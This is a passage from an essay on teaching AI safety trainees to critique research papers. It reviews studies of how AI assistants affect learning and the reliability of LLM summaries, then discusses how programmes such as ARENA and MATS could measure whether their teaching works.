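A larger trial in school mathematics had similar results. In this trial by Bastani and colleagues, described by Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, with GPT Tutor, which gave hints that teachers had helped to design, or, in the control group, with only their textbooks and notes. PsyPost reports that the practice took place in four 90-minute sessions. During practice, GPT Base users scored 48% better than the control group and GPT Tutor users 127% better, according to Tech & Learning. On a subsequent exam without the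 assistants, students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss, but its users' advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

*Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, by Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, analysed results from 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England, who each studied two short history passages for 10 to 15 minutes. Every pupil used a chatbot without taking notes for one passage. For the other, one group only took notes, and the second group took notes and used the chatbot. The pupils didn't know that a test would follow three days later.

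The first group averaged 4.9 out of 12 on comprehension for the passage with notes and 4.0 for the passage with the chatbot, a standardised difference of roughly 0.4. The second group averaged 4.1 with both notes and the chatbot, and 3.8 with the chatbot alone. No participant read a passage without either aid, so the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, which was already an old model when the experiment took place in 2024.

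The pupils misjudged what had helped them. They rated the chatbot as more helpful than notes for understanding and learning the text, and 42% preferred it, while 27% preferred notes. By contrast, Shen and Tamkin's participants who worked without the assistant correctly reported learning more.

Other studies are more favourable to assistants. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested mathematics help on 274 people and found learning gains of 17% with ChatGPT's help and 1.85% with none. In *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024), an experiment with 92 participants, people formed a more coherent picture of a topic with a chatbot than with books, but retained less. *LLMs as Academic Reading Companions* (2024) comes closest to the reading that safety trainees do. It reports better comprehension and engagement among students who read with Claude, Anthropic's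 chatbot, than among those who studied independently. But the study was small and exploratory, and the paper argues for such tools.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) gives a similar summary of the controlled experiments: AI help can immediately raise performance while people's later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and the design of the help matters a great deal. It adds that these results don't prove AI is eroding learning at scale. None of the experiments described here measured whether people became better at judging research papers.

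Better assistants than those in these trials would explain things more accurately, which should help people who ask for explanations. But people who delegate the work lose the practice however good the result is, and a more capable assistant makes delegating more tempting. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with coding agents, because users no longer have to think through what to ask. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no reliable difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 in their effect on learning, but this result may not apply to the models of late 2026.

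### How far to trust a summary or a critique

A summary can get every number right and still make a finding sound broader than it was. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- The summary drops the numbers or the group, so that "the drug helped 60% of patients in the trial" becomes "the drug helps patients".
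- It moves a result from the past tense to the present.
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Claude models overgeneralised least, in 20% of cases or fewer. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert summaries written for a medical digest.

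Telling ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies made it overgeneralise more often when summarising medical abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it overgeneralised 45% of the time when asked only for a summary, and 60% of the time when told to avoid inaccuracies.

The newest models in the study were current in March 2025, and AI companies have released several generations since, so the 60% error rate does not necessarily apply to a 2026 assistant. But the problem may not have gone away, because the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones. A research team can check its usual assistant in an afternoon by having it summarise ten papers that members know well and counting the claims that go further than the papers' results.

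The count should leave out changes of tense, since machine-learning authors often write in the present tense anyway. Scientists also drop the numbers themselves. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events" and warn that audiences may interpret such statements differently.

Even a faithful summary can mislead, because it repeats the authors' exaggerations. An accurate summary of the lie-detector paper, for example, would include the claim that probes can detect lying. A trainee can ask the assistant to report only what the researchers did and measured, leaving out the title, the abstract and every conclusion. This request adds one sentence to the prompt and uses the same idea as CREATE, in which the teacher withholds the authors' interpretation.

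Assistants can be good at finding errors, but the errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were all omissions. If that pattern holds in machine learning, an assistant may reliably catch a number that differs between the text and a table but overlook the absence of a test on unprompted lies. Litvak's result will go out of date as new assistants appear, but a programme with its own planted-flaw test can use it to check each new assistant.

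An assistant's false alarms also matter. Suppose it raises ten objections to a paper, and six are valid. A trainee who judges objections correctly nine times out of ten will keep, on average, 5.4 of the valid ones and 0.4 of the wrong ones. A trainee who can only guess will keep three valid and two wrong. That list is still 60% valid, so the trainee has only made it shorter.

### Automated feedback on reviews

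In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the roughly 45,000 reviews at the ICLR 2025 conference to receive feedback from a system based on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system sent reviewers private comments only after they had written their reviews, about an hour after submission. It suggested making vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages that might already answer a question, or suggested rewording a rude remark. The researchers designed it not to add objections of its own.

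Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. That comparison slightly favours the system, because the first figure leaves out selected reviews that were already good and received no comments. But even if reviewers revised none of those, they revised 22% of all selected reviews, so the feedback clearly made a difference.

Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues took these 100 from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, and most reviewers who received feedback did not change their reviews.

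In the published examples, reviewers used the same kind of comment in different ways. One reviewer had objected that a theorem needed a strong assumption. When asked to explain why this was a problem, the reviewer searched earlier work and cited a method that had been analysed without the assumption. Another reviewer had complained that a paper tested only image classification. The system suggested two questions to ask the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Both revisions count as improvements, but only the first reviewer appraised the paper further.

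Thakkar and colleagues measured the reviews people wrote with help, but did not test whether they wrote a better review the next time without it. The improved review is what matters to a conference, but a training programme would want to know whether people's later, unaided reviews were better too.

Before the system could tell a reviewer that they had misunderstood the paper, it had to quote a passage that proved it. As a result, it rarely made this kind of comment. A trainee can usefully ask an assistant for the same evidence and then check that the quotation is real.

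### Nanda's advice and the case against it

Nanda tells newcomers to use language models heavily from their first week. He argued in September 2025 that models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices, so beginners who avoid them are probably missing out. He recommends paying for the best models, and suggests keeping a chat open beside the paper and asking a question whenever something is confusing. He expected this part of his advice to go out of date quickly.

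He recommends that learners summarise each new paper in their own words, ask the model for critical feedback, and have it set exercises, rather than hand over the thinking. This approach seems closer to the top half of Shen and Tamkin's table than the bottom half.

Chatbots tend to flatter, which is a problem for anyone who wants criticism. Nanda's solution is to pretend that someone else wrote the text. A trainee might say that a friend wrote the critique and would be offended by anything less than brutal honesty, so that a model that wants to please has to find fault. ("Wants" is shorthand here for a habit that training produces.)

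The prompt probably produces more criticism, but some of it may be undeserved. A mentor can test this by running the prompt on a critique they consider excellent. If the assistant finds as much wrong with that critique as with the trainee's, the number of objections doesn't measure quality, and the trainee can use the objections only as a list of things to check.

Nanda also suggests putting the same question to several models and having one assess another's answer. If two models make the same point independently, he thinks it is probably not a hallucination. This is a sensible check on facts, but it works less well on judgement because models trained on much the same text may share blind spots.

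The case against heavy use is that people who never practise critique won't be able to check a model's critiques. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about code, where novices who rely on AI may not develop the skills they need to supervise it. Anthropic, where the study took place, similarly says the result matters because people will still have to catch errors when AI does high-stakes work. Safety researchers have more reason than most to take this seriously, because judging the work of AI systems is part of their job.

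Unaided reading skill matters even for trainees who will always have an assistant at work. Until assistants are so reliable that nobody needs to check them, trainees have to know when to overrule them, and practising on papers with known flaws is an easy way to learn that.

Both positions allow an assistant to explain an unfamiliar technique, and neither supports submitting its critique as one's own. They differ mainly over how soon a beginner should ask an assistant what is wrong with a paper. The experiments give some support to waiting, because people who let the assistant solve the problem generally learned less. Nanda's advice seems right for understanding terms and mathematics, and for deciding which papers to skim.

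### Rules that courses set

A programme can leave the choice to its trainees, ban assistants from some of the work, or allow them only at certain stages. The University of Colorado's *CSCI 7000-09 Fall 2026* (2026), a seminar on building AI agents, combines the last two. Students may use AI before or during their reading to understand the paper, but not to create, edit or improve any part of the critique, which is due by noon on the day of class. The course encourages AI use elsewhere, but makes this exception on the grounds that some skills improve only through independent reading, thinking and writing.

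The ban on editing is useful because a vague sentence often reflects a vague thought. If a trainee writes "the evaluation is weak" and asks an assistant to improve it, the assistant has to fill in what the weakness is. However, a trainee who writes in a second language would benefit from editing help, and ICML allowed some reviewers to use it. A reasonable compromise is to allow grammar corrections after the trainee has saved the original.

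Colorado's rule also stops students from getting automated feedback on their drafts, so they have to wait for class or ask a person. The rule is the safer choice for a graded assignment, where the teacher needs to know whose work it is. A fellowship that doesn't give grades can be more flexible.

Some people will break any rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. These were paid online workers with little reason to care about learning, so trainees would probably comply more often. Still, a programme that needs to see unaided work should have people write it in the room, which takes about an hour and avoids the need to police a ban.

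### Critique first, then ask

The following procedure gives a trainee practice on every component task before the assistant contributes an opinion.

1. While reading, the trainee asks the assistant only about background, such as a term, an equation or what an axis measures. Questions about whether the paper is right, or why the authors did something, have to wait.
2. The trainee closes the assistant and writes half a page with the central claim, the best rival explanation, the three worst flaws in order, a verdict, and what would change it. They save this version.
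3. In a new conversation that doesn't include the critique, they ask the assistant for its five most serious objections to the paper. Each must come with a quotation, or with the place where something is missing.
4. They check every objection that they hadn't thought of against the paper, and mark it valid, wrong or undecided.
5. They show the assistant their own critique as if someone else had written it, and ask which point is weakest and which is too vague to act on.
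6. They revise the critique themselves and note which changes came from the assistant. Undecided objections go to a mentor.

Suppose a trainee has written that the lie-detector team tested only one chatbot and gave no margin of error. The assistant adds two objections. The first is that 200 answers are too few to show that the probe beats guessing. The trainee can reject this by calculating the margin of error, which is about three points, while the probe's 94% accuracy is 44 points above chance. The second objection, that the probe may be detecting the instruction to lie, is valid. The trainee moves it to the top of the list and goes back to the methods section to find the sentence that should have prompted it.

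Step 3 uses a new conversation so that the assistant doesn't just comment on the draft, as a mentor who had read it first might. Step 4 takes the most time and is the easiest to skip, but a trainee who skips it is only collecting objections.

The order fits the evidence reasonably well. GPT Tutor's hints left students more of the work to do than GPT Base's answers did, and ICLR's reviewers had committed to a view before they received any comments. But neither trial tested this procedure, and parts of it could fail. Trainees who know that help is coming may write a careless first draft. They may also adopt the assistant's ranking of the flaws, and none of the studies above tested how well assistants rank them. Any improvement might come from spending longer on the paper, in which case a second reading without the assistant would work as well.

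The order could even be wrong for complete beginners, who may not know what a good critique looks like. The two programmers who had the assistant write the code first and then questioned it had the highest average score. Two people are very little evidence, but a programme could let newcomers analyse a couple of finished critiques before they write their own.

For about every third paper, the trainee should stop after step 2 and discuss the critique with a person. If these unaided critiques are no better in week eight than in week two, but the ones revised with the assistant look excellent, the assistant is responsible for most of the improvement.

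## Finding out whether a programme works

Comparing a trainee's unaided critiques from week two and week eight shows whether the trainee has improved. The people who run or fund a programme also need to know whether the course caused the improvement, and whether spending the same weeks differently would have helped more. ARENA publishes a detailed report on each cohort, and these are a good place to see what the usual evidence can show.

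### What ARENA asks its participants

ARENA surveyed all 29 participants in its seventh cohort, ARENA 7.0, just before the course began in January 2026 and again on the last day. Their average self-rating out of 10 rose from 3.7 to 7.0 in interpretability, from 4.0 to 7.0 in reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), and from 4.5 to 7.9 in designing tests for language models.

In the questions in the report, ARENA asked about skills such as programming neural networks, finding circuits and building agents, and about enjoyment, teaching and career plans, but not about reading or criticising papers. Participants replicate results from well-known papers in the interpretability week, but the corresponding question is whether they could find a circuit themselves, so someone could truthfully answer 9 and still accept a weak paper about circuits.

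ARENA also asked participants at the end how accurately they had judged their own knowledge five weeks earlier, because it was worried about the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overestimate what they know. About equal numbers said they had overestimated, underestimated and judged correctly. If they were right, the errors roughly cancel out and the starting average of 3.7 is about accurate. But this only checks one self-rating against another, and it doesn't check the final 7.0.

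Other cohorts' reports have the same limits.

| Cohort | Applicants | Finished | Interpretability self-rating | Safety jobs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | 5.6 out of 7 at the end; no starting figure | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 out of 10 | 8, most of them arranged before the course |
| ARENA 7.0, early 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 out of 10 | No figure; 4 people in hiring processes |
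| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 out of 10 | 6, all of them arranged before the course |

The 0.6-point difference in average gains does not show that ARENA 7.0 taught interpretability better than the cohorts before and after it. If individual gains typically vary by two points, two cohorts' averages would often differ by half a point by chance alone.

Cohorts may also use the scale differently. ARENA's eighth cohort rated its starting skills in reinforcement learning and testing lower than the seventh did, although 12 of its 26 members had or were working towards a doctorate. ARENA doesn't think the eighth cohort was weaker, and suggests that academics from other fields were especially aware of how much they had to learn. That is plausible, and it would mean the ratings depend on modesty as well as skill.

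The most relevant evidence on critical reading comes from participants' comments. ARENA quotes a member of the fourth cohort who gained "the confidence to tackle basically any AI safety paper or project". This is encouraging, but it only describes the participant's confidence. Some members of the eighth cohort wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong test of a language model from a weak one, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Their request suggests some demand for teaching appraisal skills.

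### What MATS learns from mentors and alumni

MATS can draw on mentors' ratings of its fellows, but none of these covers critical reading. Mentors also give the ratings during the programme, so a high score may reflect skills the fellow already had on arrival.

The coding test that MATS uses in selection shows another difficulty. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, one of the unsigned analyses of MATS's data, reports that the test modestly predicted which applicants mentors would rank in both the eighth and tenth cohorts, but didn't predict how mentors rated the people admitted to the eighth cohort. The analysis calls this a paradox. A possible explanation is that nearly everyone admitted is a good programmer, so their coding scores differ little and other qualities decide who does well. A programme that selected for critical reading could find the same thing, and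 that wouldn't mean the skill is useless.

In winter 2023–24, MATS also had alumni grade fellows' research plans and audiences rate their presentations. It reports a median of 76 out of 100 for the plans and 86 for the presentations. These are better measures than self-ratings, but fellows produced each piece of work only once, so the marks can't show whether fellows improved.

Alumni outcomes are an even less direct measure of what a course teaches. In the survey of MATS alumni, at least 83% of respondents in every cohort counted as working at an AI safety organisation. But engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and some cohorts had only four or six respondents. The employer data also look odd. All 18 respondents from one cohort counted as working at a leading AI company, and 94% of them also counted as working at a safety organisation. Either the categories overlap almost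 completely or the answers contain coding errors.

The analysis also misdescribes what alumni credited MATS with. In its own count, research or technical skill comes first with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Its summary puts connections and a stronger CV ahead of skill, but contacts and credentials come out ahead only if we add the last three categories together. So alumni do think MATS taught them something, though this is also self-reported.

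Publications are easier to check than skills, but they depend heavily on how much time has passed since the programme. All six respondents from cohort 5.0 had published since MATS, compared with 33% of the 18 from cohort 8.1, who had had much less time. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* adds that publishing depends on the mentor, the project and later opportunities. MATS staff reviewing the summer 2023 programme thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows accounted for most of the impact. If so, one person could greatly change the average career outcome, and it would take many cohorts to distinguish good teaching from one lucky admission.

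### Selection can look like teaching

About 370 people applied for 30 places on ARENA 7.0, and MATS made about 120 offers from roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026. Both programmes choose people who seem likely to succeed, so many participants would have succeeded anyway. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but applicants who were good enough to get in might have done nearly as well without the programme.

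Suppose 60% of the people a course admits would find safety jobs within a year without it, and the course raises this to 70%. Suppose also that 20% of rejected applicants find such jobs. Comparing the two groups suggests that the course raises the rate by 50 percentage points, when it raises it by 10.

ARENA's job figures show why it matters when participants received their offers. Eight people had job offers at the end of its fifth course, but ARENA says most of them already had the offers before it began and came largely to prepare for those roles. All six offers in the eighth cohort also came before the course. Better evidence of the programme's effect is that two people in the eighth cohort said they entered hiring processes because they were at ARENA.

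A programme can reduce the problem by comparing participants with people who passed the same selection but couldn't attend. Of the 34 people ARENA selected from the main round for its seventh cohort, nine couldn't attend. Five people selected for the fifth cohort and eight selected for the eighth couldn't attend either. If ARENA asked such people to take an appraisal test at the same time as participants, it would have a small comparison group with almost no extra work. They might still differ from participants, for example by having more demanding jobs.

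A lottery would be more convincing. Admissions staff probably can't rank the 25th applicant above the 40th with any confidence. They could admit the 20 strongest applicants as usual, then draw the last ten places at random from the next 20. After six rounds, they could compare 60 people admitted by the draw with 60 turned away. Some of those turned away would join other programmes, so the lottery would measure how much ARENA adds over what people would otherwise do, which is probably what a funder would want to know.

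### Teaching or research sprints

The same problem affects a public argument about whether ARENA should teach at all. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, by a MATS research manager who had been a participant and a teaching assistant at ARENA, recommends replacing the taught weeks with four one-week research projects. Applicants would need to know the existing exercises beforehand, and an optional first week would cover research engineering, project management and similar skills.

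The research manager argues that ARENA's exercises are small and have definite right answers, whereas researchers have to decide what to test and how. On this view, ARENA helps people mostly by signalling their ability to other programmes. The evidence is that many participants had done safety research before they arrived, and that four people from ARBOx, a two-week version of ARENA, went on to selective fellowships.

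James Hindmarch, ARENA's programme lead, replied in the comments that the ARBOx alumni could equally be evidence that a structured course makes people better applicants. He thought that week-long projects were worth running alongside ARENA, but that beginners would need at least as much help from teaching assistants. Many research programmes already exist, but fewer teach technical skills. An ARBOx organiser added that participants rated the course 9.15 out of 10 for help with technical skills, well above their rating of its value as a signal, but warned that such ratings can mislead.

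A former participant who had since completed MATS disagreed. They valued the confidence, the contacts and being around researchers, but said that solving the exercises had not made them much better at research. They thought the hard parts of research were taste, asking the right questions and a sense of good experimental design. Critical reading requires similar skills, so this is the most relevant testimony in the exchange, although it comes from one person.

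Hindmarch mentioned an unpublished check which found that attending ARENA made a difference for applicants on the margin of acceptance, but acknowledged that signalling could explain this. He expected research sprints to be more effective for people who already knew ARENA's material, but doubted that enough applicants would learn it on their own. The research manager agreed that ARENA is better than no programme, and said they really disagreed about how it compares with four weeks of sprints. Both accepted that this is hard to measure.

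The proposal cites Nanda's warning against reading for a long time before starting research. But ARENA's taught part lasts four weeks, most of it spent coding, so it fits within the month he allows for learning the basics. His advice therefore supports adding sprints after ARENA more than replacing ARENA with them. ARENA has also moved slightly towards sprints by adding a hackathon to its eighth course, alongside the final project.

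Neither side has evidence about critical reading. Sprints might teach it, because people who plan an experiment have to ask what results would count against their idea. But someone can spend a week getting code to run without ever questioning the paper it is based on.

### A trial within one cohort

A programme can test a module without denying it to anyone by randomly splitting the cohort in two and having the halves take the same two modules in opposite orders. In a programme of ARENA's length, for example, the module being tested could be a week of critical appraisal, with planted-flaw exercises, a mock review and feedback on critiques.

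| Stage | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either module | Critiques two papers | Critiques two papers |
| First week | Appraisal | Reinforcement learning |
| Between the modules | Critiques two new papers | Critiques two new papers |
| Second week | Reinforcement learning | Appraisal |

The important comparison is the one made after the first module and before the second, when only group A has studied appraisal. Both groups have worked equally hard for a week by then, so the trial compares the appraisal module with other teaching rather than with free time. Reinforcement learning is a better topic for the other group's week than testing language models, which may itself teach some appraisal.

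ARENA has already swapped the order of its modules on reinforcement learning and testing language models, between its fourth and fifth cohorts, and saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with them. Teaching two modules at once is harder than reordering them, because the cohort normally shares morning lectures. The programme would need a second room and a second teacher for two weeks, and participants in the eighth cohort already complained about crowding.

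The groups will also talk to each other. Participants often named lunch and dinner as the times when they learned most about the field, so group B would pick up some of the appraisal module at meals. This would make the module look less effective than it is. The organisers can at least keep programming pairs within one group, but separating people at meals would probably do the programme more harm than good.

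Two markers score the critiques as in any planted-flaw test, but they also mustn't know which group each critique came from, so someone else first removes remarks that reveal this, such as "as we saw on Tuesday". The programme chooses its main measure in advance, such as the share of planted flaws found minus the share of false alarms. If it tried ten unrelated measures and the module had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would look statistically significant.

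The same design could test part of the argument over sprints if a one-week research project replaced the appraisal module. It would show whether a week of research improves critiques more than a week of exercises does, but not which produces better researchers two years later.

### How many participants are enough

With equal groups of *n* people, the smallest standardised difference a trial can reliably detect is about

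(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / *n*)

The 1.96 comes from the usual significance test, which gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With 15 people in each group, the result is 2.8 × √(2/15), or about 1.0.

| Cohorts of 30 | People per group | Smallest difference detected with 80% power | Margin of error |
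|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1.0 | ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.7 | ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.5 | ± 0.4 |
| 12 | 180 | 0.3 | ± 0.2 |
| 26 | 390 | 0.2 | ± 0.1 |

A trial with one cohort can reliably detect only an effect about as large as the one in MacRae's trial with surgeons, whose control group received very little teaching. The effect will probably be smaller if the control group gets a week of other teaching. If the true effect size were 0.5, the trial would detect it only about one time in four. An estimate would have to be at least 0.7 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate the benefit by at least 40%.

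A programme can learn very little from a single cohort that shows no significant difference. An estimated effect of 0.3 with a margin of error of 0.7 would fit anything from moderate harm to a very large benefit, so it wouldn't be a good reason to drop the module.

A programme can detect smaller effects by pooling several cohorts. ARENA's fifth, seventh and eighth cohorts had 28, 29 and 26 people, and ARENA gives 27 for the sixth, a total of 110 in 14 months. That is enough to detect a difference of 0.53 standard deviations. The organisers should compare groups within each cohort before combining the results, because one cohort may be stronger than the next. They also have to keep the module much the same throughout, which is difficult for a team that usually revises its course between cohorts.

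MATS could find out faster whether a workshop on critical appraisal works, because it has about 120 fellows in a cohort. It could give half of them the workshop early in the programme and the rest the same workshop a few weeks later. Its fellows work on very different topics, though, so a test paper on interpretability would suit some much better than others.

The critiques written before the modules make the trial more sensitive, because they can be used to adjust for each person's starting skill. If early and later scores correlate at 0.5, this adjustment reduces the smallest detectable difference by about 13%. A trial with one cohort could then detect a difference of roughly 0.9, and a trial with four could detect 0.44.

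### Cost, practice and fairness

Marking is the main extra cost. Thirty people who critique four papers each produce 120 critiques. If two markers each spend 15 minutes on every critique, marking takes 60 hours and costs £2,400 at £40 an hour. Four cohorts would cost £9,600. Preparing the test papers might take another 80 hours, or £3,200, for a total of £12,800, excluding the second teacher and room. That total is about 1.6% of the £817,200 grant to ARENA recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025).

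At 90 minutes per paper, participants spend six hours on four critiques, or about one working day at ARENA. They get more from the exercise if staff go through the planted flaws afterwards, but that would give away the answers, so the best time for it is after both modules, with a request not to pass the papers on to later cohorts.

People may also improve simply because they have taken the test before. This could easily inflate a before-and-after comparison, but it shouldn't create a gap between the two groups, since both take the test equally often. The programme should still rotate the papers between the two test dates, because higher scores on an easier second paper could be mistaken for progress.

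Group A has another advantage because its module includes planted-flaw exercises, the same format the test uses. Its members might learn to look for the kinds of flaw that testers plant without becoming better readers. To check this, the organisers can also have everyone critique one unaltered paper and ask a researcher who knows the topic to judge which group noticed more of its real weaknesses.

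Everyone receives both modules, so the random order seems fair to most participants. Staff should still explain the trial before people agree to take part, and promise not to use the scores in references or in selection for later programmes. Trainees who think they could lose a fellowship over a low score have a reason to get help from a chatbot, which would also invalidate their scores.

However, teaching everyone ends the comparison after the second week. The programme could test whether participants still read well six months later, but group B would have had the same training, so there would be no untrained group to compare them with. To find out whether the skill lasts, the programme could pay people who lost an admissions lottery to take the same test.
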